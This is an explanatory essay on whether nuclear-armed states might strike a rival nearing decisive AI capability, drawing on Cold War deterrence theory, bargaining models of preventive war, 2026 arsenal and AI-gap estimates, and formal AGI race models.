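# Nuclear deterrence and the risk of attack on a rival nearing decisive AI capability

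## The question and the ideas it rests on

States keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attacks by other states. Advanced artificial intelligence could weaken that protection if a rival used it to find and destroy the weapons before launch, or to shoot them down in flight. Writers on nuclear strategy and on AI have therefore begun to ask whether a nuclear-armed state would attack a rival it believed was close to gaining such a capability.

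Suppose two nuclear-armed states compete in AI and one is ahead. The trailing state's intelligence services report that the leader's systems are improving fast and may be able to neutralise the trailing state's nuclear force in a year or two. For now the force still works. The trailing state has to choose between waiting and attacking, even if the reports are false. If it waits, the reports may prove wrong or it may catch up, but it may also end up permanently at the leader's mercy. If it attacks, it risks a nuclear war over something that has not happened yet.

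### Deterrence, and how a state could lose it

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. In nuclear deterrence, the expected loss comes from retaliation, so enough weapons must survive an attack to retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When two states both have it, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). A disarming first strike would end MAD by destroying or disabling so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival could not retaliate effectively.

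A country needs only a few surviving warheads to deter an attack. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten," according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), attributes roughly 620 warheads to China, so by Trump's standard an attacker would have to stop more than 98 per cent of them.

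An attacker gets more than one chance to stop each warhead, so it could stop nearly all of them without coming close to perfection at any one stage. It can destroy the weapon on the ground, cut the link to the people who would order its launch, or intercept it in flight. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike destroys 90 per cent of 620 warheads, leaving 62. If half of those never receive a launch order, 31 fly, and if defences stop four in five of them, about six arrive.

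*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, threaten command and control through cyberattack, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI will probably help the side that hides as well as the side that seeks, through better decoys or fake imagery fed into a satellite's data. The leaders of a trailing state would act on what they believed AI could do, which may differ from its actual capabilities.

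A state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack matters most in a crisis. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first. It is high when both sides trust their second-strike forces. It drops when one side suspects that its weapons would not survive, since it then has a reason to fire early. That side may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. This makes a disarming strike harder to carry out, but it also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

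Precautions of this sort easily produce a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Missile defence is the standard example. It protects the country that builds it, but it would also intercept missiles a rival fired back after that country struck first.

### What the trailing state fears

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems would do AI research and produce systems that are better at it, which would produce better ones still. Rendall and colleagues, like many others, call this an intelligence explosion. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates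 have quickly moved to earlier dates since then, and a few researchers hold that AGI is already here.

A trailing state would fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Because the advantage must last, a huge lead of six months is decisive only if the holder uses that time to do something its rivals cannot undo, such as disarming them.

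There are decent reasons to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive in this sense. Some analysts Rendall and colleagues survey expect espionage to erode any advantage. The Modern War Institute essay draws on Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and power, to argue that technologies such as electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them. But nobody has experience with a technology that speeds up its own development.

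### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side will attack within hours or days and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when it could remain at peace for now but expects the other side to become too strong later, and would rather fight now than be weaker in a later war or have no say at all.

Bombing a rival's data centres because they might produce a superintelligence next year would be a preventive attack. Much writing on AI calls it "preemptive", which is somewhat misleading because it makes the attack sound forced. That word suits a government that expects missiles tomorrow and has almost no options, but a government that expects to fall behind next year still has quite a few.

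The two motives can overlap, though. Suppose the trailing state's leaders have worried for a year about the leading state's AI, and then a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. If they now suspect that a disarming strike is already possible, their worry becomes urgent. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. The Modern War Institute essay says uncertainty could drive states into arms racing and more aggressive spying, or it could reduce the temptation to strike first, presumably because a would-be attacker cannot trust its own estimates either.

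"Attack" here could mean a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres or a nuclear strike. The milder kinds matter to nuclear deterrence because the victim may retaliate with something worse.

### What has to hold for an attack to follow

For a race in AI to end in a preventive attack, the trailing state's leaders have to pass through four steps:

1. They see signs that the rival has, or will soon have, a lead in AI.
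2. They believe that the lead will be decisive and lasting.
3. They believe that an attack would stop it.
4. They judge that waiting is worse than the risk of nuclear war.

Signs of superintelligence will probably be unclear. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. No comparable means of detection exists for superintelligence, so a government could miss it or mistake an impressive product launch for it.

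Policymakers may also be slow to believe that a rival is gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which they think lowers the risk of preventive war but raises other risks. They also doubt that an attack would work, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and striking American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

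The four steps affect one another, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent probably understates the risk of attack. At 50 per cent each, that method gives about 6 per cent. But a government convinced that permanent subjection is coming will see value in even a poor chance of preventing it, and will accept more danger to take that chance. All four steps also depend on what leaders believe, so a government could attack over a lead that does not exist or take no action against a real one.

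An attack must also look better than everything else the trailing state could do:

- It can try to catch up by putting more money, chips and people into its own AI.
- It can steal the technology. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).
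- It can build more nuclear weapons, so that more would survive. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy whom Semafor quotes, traces China's present build-up largely to a belief that perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness.
- It can put its weapons on higher alert, up to launch on warning.
- It can bargain for limits on AI or a share in the benefits, if it can get round the commitment problem: the inability of a rising state to promise believably that it will not exploit its future strength.
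- It can accept second place.

Sabotage short of war falls between these and an outright attack. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would base a deterrence regime on such sabotage.

### Arsenals and treaties at the end of 2026

*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the following estimates of the three largest arsenals for early 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational delivery systems, and the total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

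| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is still developing its early-warning system, which limits how far it could rely on launch on warning today. On paper, then, the country most likely to find itself trailing the United States in AI also has a nuclear force more vulnerable to a disarming strike than Russia's. That is changing as China builds up its arsenal. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads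 by 2030, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

Such projections have a mixed record. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Estimates of a rival's AI deserve at least as much suspicion, since American intelligence was off by a factor of two even on warheads, which can be counted.

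No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian arsenals, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty was already weak by then, because on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 and President Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said after the expiry that they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wanted a new treaty to include China, and China refused.

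On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association, their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, although Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work among what it calls three nuclear "peers". That term overstates the size of China's arsenal, since even the highest Pentagon projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half of the current American stockpile.

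### How far apart American and Chinese AI are

The United States leads in AI and China is second. Estimates of the gap vary a good deal depending on who measures it and when.

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index of AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. An American government testing centre put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts that finding with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Britain's AI Security Institute put China's leading open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025,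 according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. China Daily, a state newspaper, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

One model's scores show how unstable these comparisons are. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, three points below the best American model (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Some weeks later it scored 47 and the leader 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew because Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, not because Kimi had got worse. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026)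 put Kimi 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

The American lead looks most durable in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips and better defences against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

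A lag of seven or nine months would hardly matter in ordinary military competition, but it would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, the trailing state would be behind by almost six years of progress at the old pace. Public rankings might not show this gap in time, since they mostly cover released models.

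Perceptions of the AI race already differ from measured capabilities. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win, although evaluations consistently show its models months behind. She attributes this to anxiety more than to capability. Chinese officials also warn of AI-driven threats to security. Both countries could feel that they are the one about to lose.

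### The kinds of evidence

No state has yet gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI or attacked another to prevent it from doing so, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often fear of such an advantage leads to an attack. The evidence comes from related subjects. Cold War theory covers why states might strike first, but it was developed with bombers and missiles in mind. Formal models are used to derive what rational states would do in a race, under assumptions that nobody can yet check. Strategists argue over whether threats of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance, mostly by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Engineers and physicists can study how AI might help find submarines or intercept missiles, but they have to guess what a superintelligence would add.

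The historical cases are real decisions by frightened governments, some of which had misread the threat, but they all concern other technologies. Official statements come from the states that would have to decide whether to attack, and those states have reasons to bluff or to reassure. War games can simulate that decision, but their players do not bear the consequences.

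## Cold War theory on why states strike first

American strategists began writing about the temptation to strike first in the late 1950s, when the weapons most at risk were bombers on runways. Their work and later political science offer two explanations for why a state that would prefer peace might still attack. Reciprocal fear of a surprise attack can lead it to preempt, and a commitment problem can lead it to start a preventive war.

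### The advantage of going first

In 1958 most Western commentators thought a major war was close to impossible because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the US Air Force, disagreed. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argues that people underrated how hard it is to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The retaliatory force has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered.

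One journalist wrote that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving an attack by that many missiles at around one in a million, even if the bombers were dispersed and heavily sheltered.

Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison of risks. Soviet leaders might find an attack safer than waiting if they were losing a smaller war, facing revolt in Eastern Europe or expecting an American strike. And if each side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, then, like gunfighters in a Western, each would have a decent chance of surviving only if it struck first.

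Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses nothing if peace holds, 10 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. Suppose also that a state that chooses to attack always strikes before its rival can. If the state strikes, it loses 10 for certain. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that its rival attacks. It therefore does better by striking if it puts that probability above 10 per cent. Now suppose a new technology lets it destroy more of the rival's weapons on the ground, so that it loses only 2 by striking first. The threshold falls to 2 per cent, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to make striking the better choice, even though the state is no more aggressive than before.

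Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck first)

In the example, the critical risk is 10 divided by 100, or 10 per cent. A secure second-strike force protects its owner by making it nearly as bad for a rival to strike first as to be struck. When the two are equally bad, the critical risk is 100 per cent, and the rival would rather wait even if it were certain of being attacked.

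Ellsberg applied the idea to a plan to put American missiles in Europe. The missiles would stand in the open at fixed sites, where a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, so they would add almost nothing to America's ability to retaliate. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the Soviet loss from being struck first is 200 instead of 100, and nothing else changes, the Soviet critical risk drops from 10 to 5 per cent, which gives the Soviet Union a stronger reason to attack. An AI system that was good at finding a rival's missiles but did nothing to protect its owner's would have much the same effect.

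### Reciprocal fear

Ellsberg's formula takes the fear of attack as given. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides' fears could feed each other. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would rather leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on without end.

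Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), modeled the decision to strike first as a game. Each player gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one and 0 if both attack at once, so peace is the best outcome for both. Schelling then gave each player a known probability of attacking anyway, through madness or accident.

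Surprisingly, the fear does not build up gradually. If the probability is 20 per cent for each player, both can see that peace is still the better bet, and neither attacks. Each also knows that the danger is too small to make the other attack, so neither has any further reason for fear. If the probability goes above 50 per cent for either player, both attack at once.

Schelling found two changes that bring the escalation back. The first is nervousness. If people become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, they will frighten each other. The second is an unreliable warning system, which can cause escalation even between calm governments. Such a system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that grows more worried will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more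 likely to launch its weapons on a false alarm, so its rival has good reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both states end up in more danger even though each is acting sensibly.

Two rival states would gain from agreeing to react more slowly to signs of an attack. Schelling found that, under some conditions, two evenly matched states would do even better with no warning systems at all. But neither state could check in advance how the other would interpret an ambiguous signal.

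Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that the states most willing to automate warning and launch in risky ways will be those that doubt their second-strike capability. Automation can speed up analysis and give leaders more time, but it can also lead operators to defer to a machine in a crisis that may be unlike anything its designers foresaw. AI has become far less brittle since 2019, but that has presumably also made people more willing to defer to it. A trailing state frightened by a rival's AI might therefore use its own AI for nuclear warning and launch, where a mistake would do the most harm.

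Schelling's remedies can sound perverse. He thought a state could benefit from reducing its own capacity for surprise, or from paying for a better warning system on the other side. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He also thought that larger arsenals could be safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country owns 200, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. The attacker needs more than 800 if the country owns 400, and more than 2,400 if it owns 800.

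By this reasoning, China's nuclear build-up could make both sides less inclined to strike first. But that assumes an attacker has to destroy the missiles one by one. If AI let an attacker cut off the people who give the launch order, a force of 800 missiles might be as useless as one of 200.

### Attempts to measure stability

RAND analysts tried to turn these ideas into numbers that could guide the choice of weapons. Besides the critical risk, Ellsberg proposed measuring the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking. When the gap is wide, a government can suffer a shock, such as losing an ally or failing in a limited war, and still be deterred from attacking.

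Near the end of the Cold War, Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND built an index of first-strike stability. For each side, they divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplied the two ratios. A score of 1 means neither side gains by going first. If both sides face the costs of 10 and 100 used above, each ratio is 0.1 and the index is 0.01. If striking first costs each side only 2, the index is 0.0004.

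Planners could use such an index to compare one mix of forces with another, but it doesn't measure the probability of war. Two friendly countries with vulnerable weapons would score very badly even though they would probably never fight. Other RAND researchers defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a nuclear first strike over a long period, such as the next century, and proposed studying it with computer models of how national leaders reason. That likelihood is closer to what people want to know, but nobody can check an estimate of it. In an index for the AI era, the costs used to calculate the score would also depend on guesses about what a superintelligence could do.

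### Preventive war as a commitment problem

A state can have a reason to start a war even when it is sure no attack is coming. War destroys lives and wealth, so in principle some settlement would always leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

One of his answers is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have reasons to lie about them. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to issue them even if it were bluffing. A trailing state that threatens war over AI could be disbelieved for the same reason.

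Another reason is the commitment problem, in which the rising state can't credibly promise restraint. Powell (2006) worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* when this leads to war.

Two states dispute a prize. The declining state counts the present as 1 and the whole of the future as W. If it fights now, it has a chance p of winning and keeping the prize for good, which is worth p(1 + W) before the cost of the war. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later its chance of winning will have fallen to q, and the rising state will then give it no more than it could get by fighting, which is qW before costs. If war costs the same now or later, the cost cancels out. The declining state fights if

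p(1 + W) > 1 + qW, or equivalently p + W(p − q) > 1

Suppose p is 0.4 and W is 4. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, the left side is 0.4 + 4 × 0.3, or 1.6, and the state goes to war. If the chance is about to fall only to 0.3, the left side is 0.8 and peace is possible. The state that fights is already weaker and will probably lose, but it fights because its chances are about to get much worse. The speed of the decline also matters. If the same fall from 0.4 to 0.1 came in three equal steps, with time to renegotiate after each, no single step would be large enough to cause a war.

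Powell's own condition is stricter because he does not let the cost cancel. In his model war destroys a share d of the prize. A later peace saves that share, and the declining state can capture the saving when it bargains. In the notation used here, it fights if

(1 − d)[p + W(p − q)] > 1 + Wd

When d is zero, this is the simple version. When d is above zero, war is harder to justify. In the example where the chance falls to 0.1, the state fights only if war would destroy less than about 11 per cent of the prize. The simple version therefore overstates the danger when war is very destructive.

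Both versions assume that two unified, rational governments agree about the odds, that a war ends in complete victory for one side, and that the shift in power is certain and permanent. An AI race fits these assumptions poorly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that America's rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up. Such doubts greatly weaken the motive for war. If the trailing state's leaders see a one in three chance that their odds will fall to 0.1, and otherwise expect them to stay at 0.4, their average expectation is 0.3, and the example ends in peace.

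Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war usually come from a deliberate decision to arm. The simple version also leaves out this decision. A state that expects to be attacked for arming may decide against it, provided its rival can see what it is doing, which may be a hard condition to meet with AI.

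Patell and Guest see two difficulties with the leading state promising restraint. The gains from exploiting a decisive advantage might far exceed any penalty for breaking the promise, and a sincere government might be replaced or change its mind once it had the power. They still think partial reassurance could help, since a rival that is already unsure needs less of it to stay below the threshold for war.

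### What nuclear retaliation changes

When nuclear retaliation is certain, d approaches 1 and there is no longer a case for preventive war. In Powell's model, once war would destroy more than half of the prize, no shift in power is large enough to justify it, even for a state that is sure to win today and sure to lose tomorrow. One reason is that victory would be worth so little. The other is that the rising state would also suffer if it fought later, so it can't take everything from a rival that is still able to retaliate. A second-strike force therefore gives the trailing state some protection in the future, so it has less to fear from waiting.

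The trailing state fears losing that protection. If AI could disarm it, war would be ruinous now but would do little damage to the leading state later, so the assumption that war is equally destructive fails. A trailing state that expects to have nothing once it falls behind fights if p(1 − d)(1 + W) is greater than 1. A leader who counts the future as 99 times as important as the present (W = 99) would go to war for a one in ten chance of keeping a fifth of the prize, because 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 is 2. A leader who equates falling behind with national extinction is in roughly this position.

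A leader who thinks second place means extinction has reason to strike first only if they also believe that something would survive a nuclear war. If both mean extinction, waiting is better because it buys time. Wohlstetter thought people used the word "extinction" too loosely. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he could imagine Soviet planners expecting to keep their losses in a nuclear war well below that.

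A conventional strike on a data centre might bring a nuclear response, a conventional one or none, so a leader would give the prospect of nuclear war less weight than if it were certain. Patell and Guest think that a government that sees a threat to its survival could accept a risk of nuclear war. A leader who equates second place with extinction could see such a threat, even though that belief looks mistaken in most circumstances.

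### Spirals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave one explanation of how leaders come to believe that a rival is planning aggression. Each state believes that its own arms are defensive and assumes that the rival knows this too. So when the rival arms in response, the first state concludes that the rival must be hostile and arms further, and the rival draws the same conclusion. After some years, two governments that wanted only to be safe may each have a lot of evidence that seems to show the other is planning aggression.

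Jervis contrasted this spiral with the situation deterrence theorists usually have in mind, in which an aggressive state is looking for weakness. The two situations call for nearly opposite policies, because threats make a frightened state more dangerous and concessions encourage an aggressive one. A government often can't tell which kind of state it is facing.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI meets the second condition. The same data centre could design drugs, protect a power grid or locate a rival's submarines, and it would look the same to an outside observer in each case. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will make attacking easier than defending.

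A spiral usually takes years, while reciprocal fear can run its course in hours. The spiral can determine how suspicious each side already is when a crisis begins. In Ellsberg's terms, that suspicion is the estimated probability of attack that leaders compare with their critical risk.

### Competition in risk-taking

Schelling started from a weakness in deterrence: a threat to begin a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicide. But a government that would never choose nuclear war can still believably threaten to make one more likely, by starting something that might get out of control, such as a limited war or a military alert. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

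Schelling thought the risk of disaster in a crisis was real because governments do not fully control what they do. They act on ambiguous warnings and commit themselves to positions from which they can't retreat. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. Each side can therefore raise the shared risk and hope that the other backs down first. Schelling came to describe this as a competition in risk-taking, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example.

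The side with more at stake has reason to run more risk, even if it is weaker. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the leading state would lose 5 by pausing an AI project, it should accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war to avoid pausing. If the trailing state would lose 40 by letting the project go ahead, it should accept up to 40 per cent. The trailing state should win that contest. But if the leading state also believes its future is at stake, and puts its loss from pausing at 40, neither has much reason to give way until the risk of war approaches 40 per cent.

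A limited attack might appeal to a trailing state because its leaders would only have to prefer some chance of nuclear war, rather than certain nuclear war, to second place. They might well underestimate that chance.

### Slow leads and sudden crises

A lead in AI that grows over months or years fits the preventive war model best. The trailing state has time to see its position getting worse, and the leading state can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, likewise puts more weight on this commitment problem than on private information. Powell adds that the expense of a long arms race can also motivate war. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United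 States to war or to dictatorship.

Reciprocal fear applies to sudden crises. If two navies face each other near Taiwan and radar shows something strange, the balance of power in five years matters less than what the other side may do that night.

Powell shows that the two mechanisms share some mathematics. A state that could strike first but waits gives its rival the chance to do so, which amounts to a large and very fast shift in power. In his model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy more than half of the prize, no first-strike advantage is large enough to make bargaining fail.

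Mobile missiles, slower alert procedures and a working hotline make reciprocal fear less dangerous. They do less to reassure a government that expects to be helpless in three years, although weapons that could survive an attack even then would help a good deal.

The worst case is probably a crisis that breaks out late in a slow shift in power. If the state whose critical risk was 10 per cent expects the present peace to end in subjection, it might value peace at −5 instead of 0. Its critical risk then falls to 5 divided by 95, or about 5 per cent. If peace is worth −10, it is no better than striking first, and the slightest fear of attack is enough to make the state strike. Below −10, the state would attack without any such fear, which is pure preventive war. A false alarm that leaders would have ignored two years earlier could therefore start a war, even if the evidence of an attack were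 no stronger.

### Objections to the rational models

All these calculations use invented numbers. Nobody can observe how much a leader values peace, and a small change in the guess can change the predicted result from peace to war. Ellsberg acknowledged this when he called his framework, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". It is good for showing that a plan which looks safe by one measure is dangerous by another, but not for measuring how close a real government is to attacking.

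Members of a government also differ in their interests and judgments. Powell himself shows that a ruling faction may prefer a war that is bad for the country if victory would help it stay in power. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated. That seems especially likely with AI, where well-informed experts disagree about what the technology will be able to do in two years. Their disagreement might delay an attack, but it might equally let a frightened leader pick the most alarming estimate.

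Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises could look the same in every way an outsider can measure, yet only one might end in war. Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, analysts can use even a correct theory only to identify conditions that make an attack more likely, such as vulnerable weapons and a fast shift in power, and not to forecast a particular attack.

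Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a different objection, that models of the commitment problem explain why fighting starts but not how it would solve the problem. Destroying a rival's AI data centres, for example, might delay its programme by a year or two, but the rival would keep its researchers and probably much of its knowledge, and it would now have a grievance. The trailing state could soon face the same decision again. Powell's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the loser is eliminated, an assumption that fits poorly with a strike on a nuclear-armed United States or China.

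The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars since 1816 in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), so mutual fear of attack rarely seems to be enough by itself to start a war. Wohlstetter warned that the United States might lack the power to deter a Soviet attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but no attack came. Perhaps the Americans prevented one by taking such warnings seriously and putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Or perhaps Soviet leaders were never close to attacking, and far less than Wohlstetter thought necessary would have deterred them. If the second explanation is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall far behind in AI before its leaders seriously considered a first strike.

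## Formal models and structured assessments of an AGI race

Since 2024 several researchers have modelled an AGI race directly rather than by analogy with bombers and missiles. Most ask whether two countries would slow down for the sake of safety, and leave out war. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), for instance, mention in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals may attack a state whose new technology threatens to shift the balance of power, then turn to the dangers of the technology itself. Of four more recent models, only one gives a state the option of attacking. The other three are still useful because each quantifies how much a state expects to lose by coming second, and its temptation to attack depends on that loss.

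### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a country would release an AGI that might destroy it. Two countries are working on AGI. At any moment each can deploy what it has or wait, and the race ends when one of them deploys. The model has five main quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI, which changes unpredictably over time.
- I is the cost of the investment needed to deploy it.
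- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers want. Tan sets it at 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning, so each extra year helps less than the one before.
- D is the damage each country suffers if the AGI is misaligned.
- S is the share of V that goes to the country that comes second. Tan expects it to be close to zero.

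The country that deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both because a misaligned AGI would ruin everyone. When a country asks whether it would rather be first or second, the damage therefore cancels out, and it prefers to be first as soon as V passes

I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

A country without a rival would ask whether deploying is better than doing nothing. It would wait until V passed

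[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]

The range between these two values is the "suicide region", in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose S is 0, I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50 per cent. A country in a race deploys once V reaches 2, while a country without a rival waits until V reaches 102. Making the catastrophe ten times worse, by raising D to 1,000, increases the second threshold to 1,002 but leaves the first at 2, so it does not slow the race.

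Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the same letters take on new meanings. V is now what a state would gain by disarming its rival, I is the cost of mounting the strike, D is the cost of nuclear war, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. A state that doesn't strike survives, so Tan sets the value of waiting at zero. The state strikes only if V is greater than

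V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With I at 1 and D at 100, V* is 910 when a first strike has a 10 per cent chance of success and about 12 when it has a 90 per cent chance. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike, but this effect weakens quickly as disarming strikes become more reliable.

| Probability of success (π) | First strike, D = 100 | First strike, D = 1,000 | Deploying AGI in a race, any D |
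|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 1.0 |

Tan gives two reasons why an AGI race lacks this restraint. The winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate, and a misaligned AGI would ruin the loser anyway, so waiting would not protect it.

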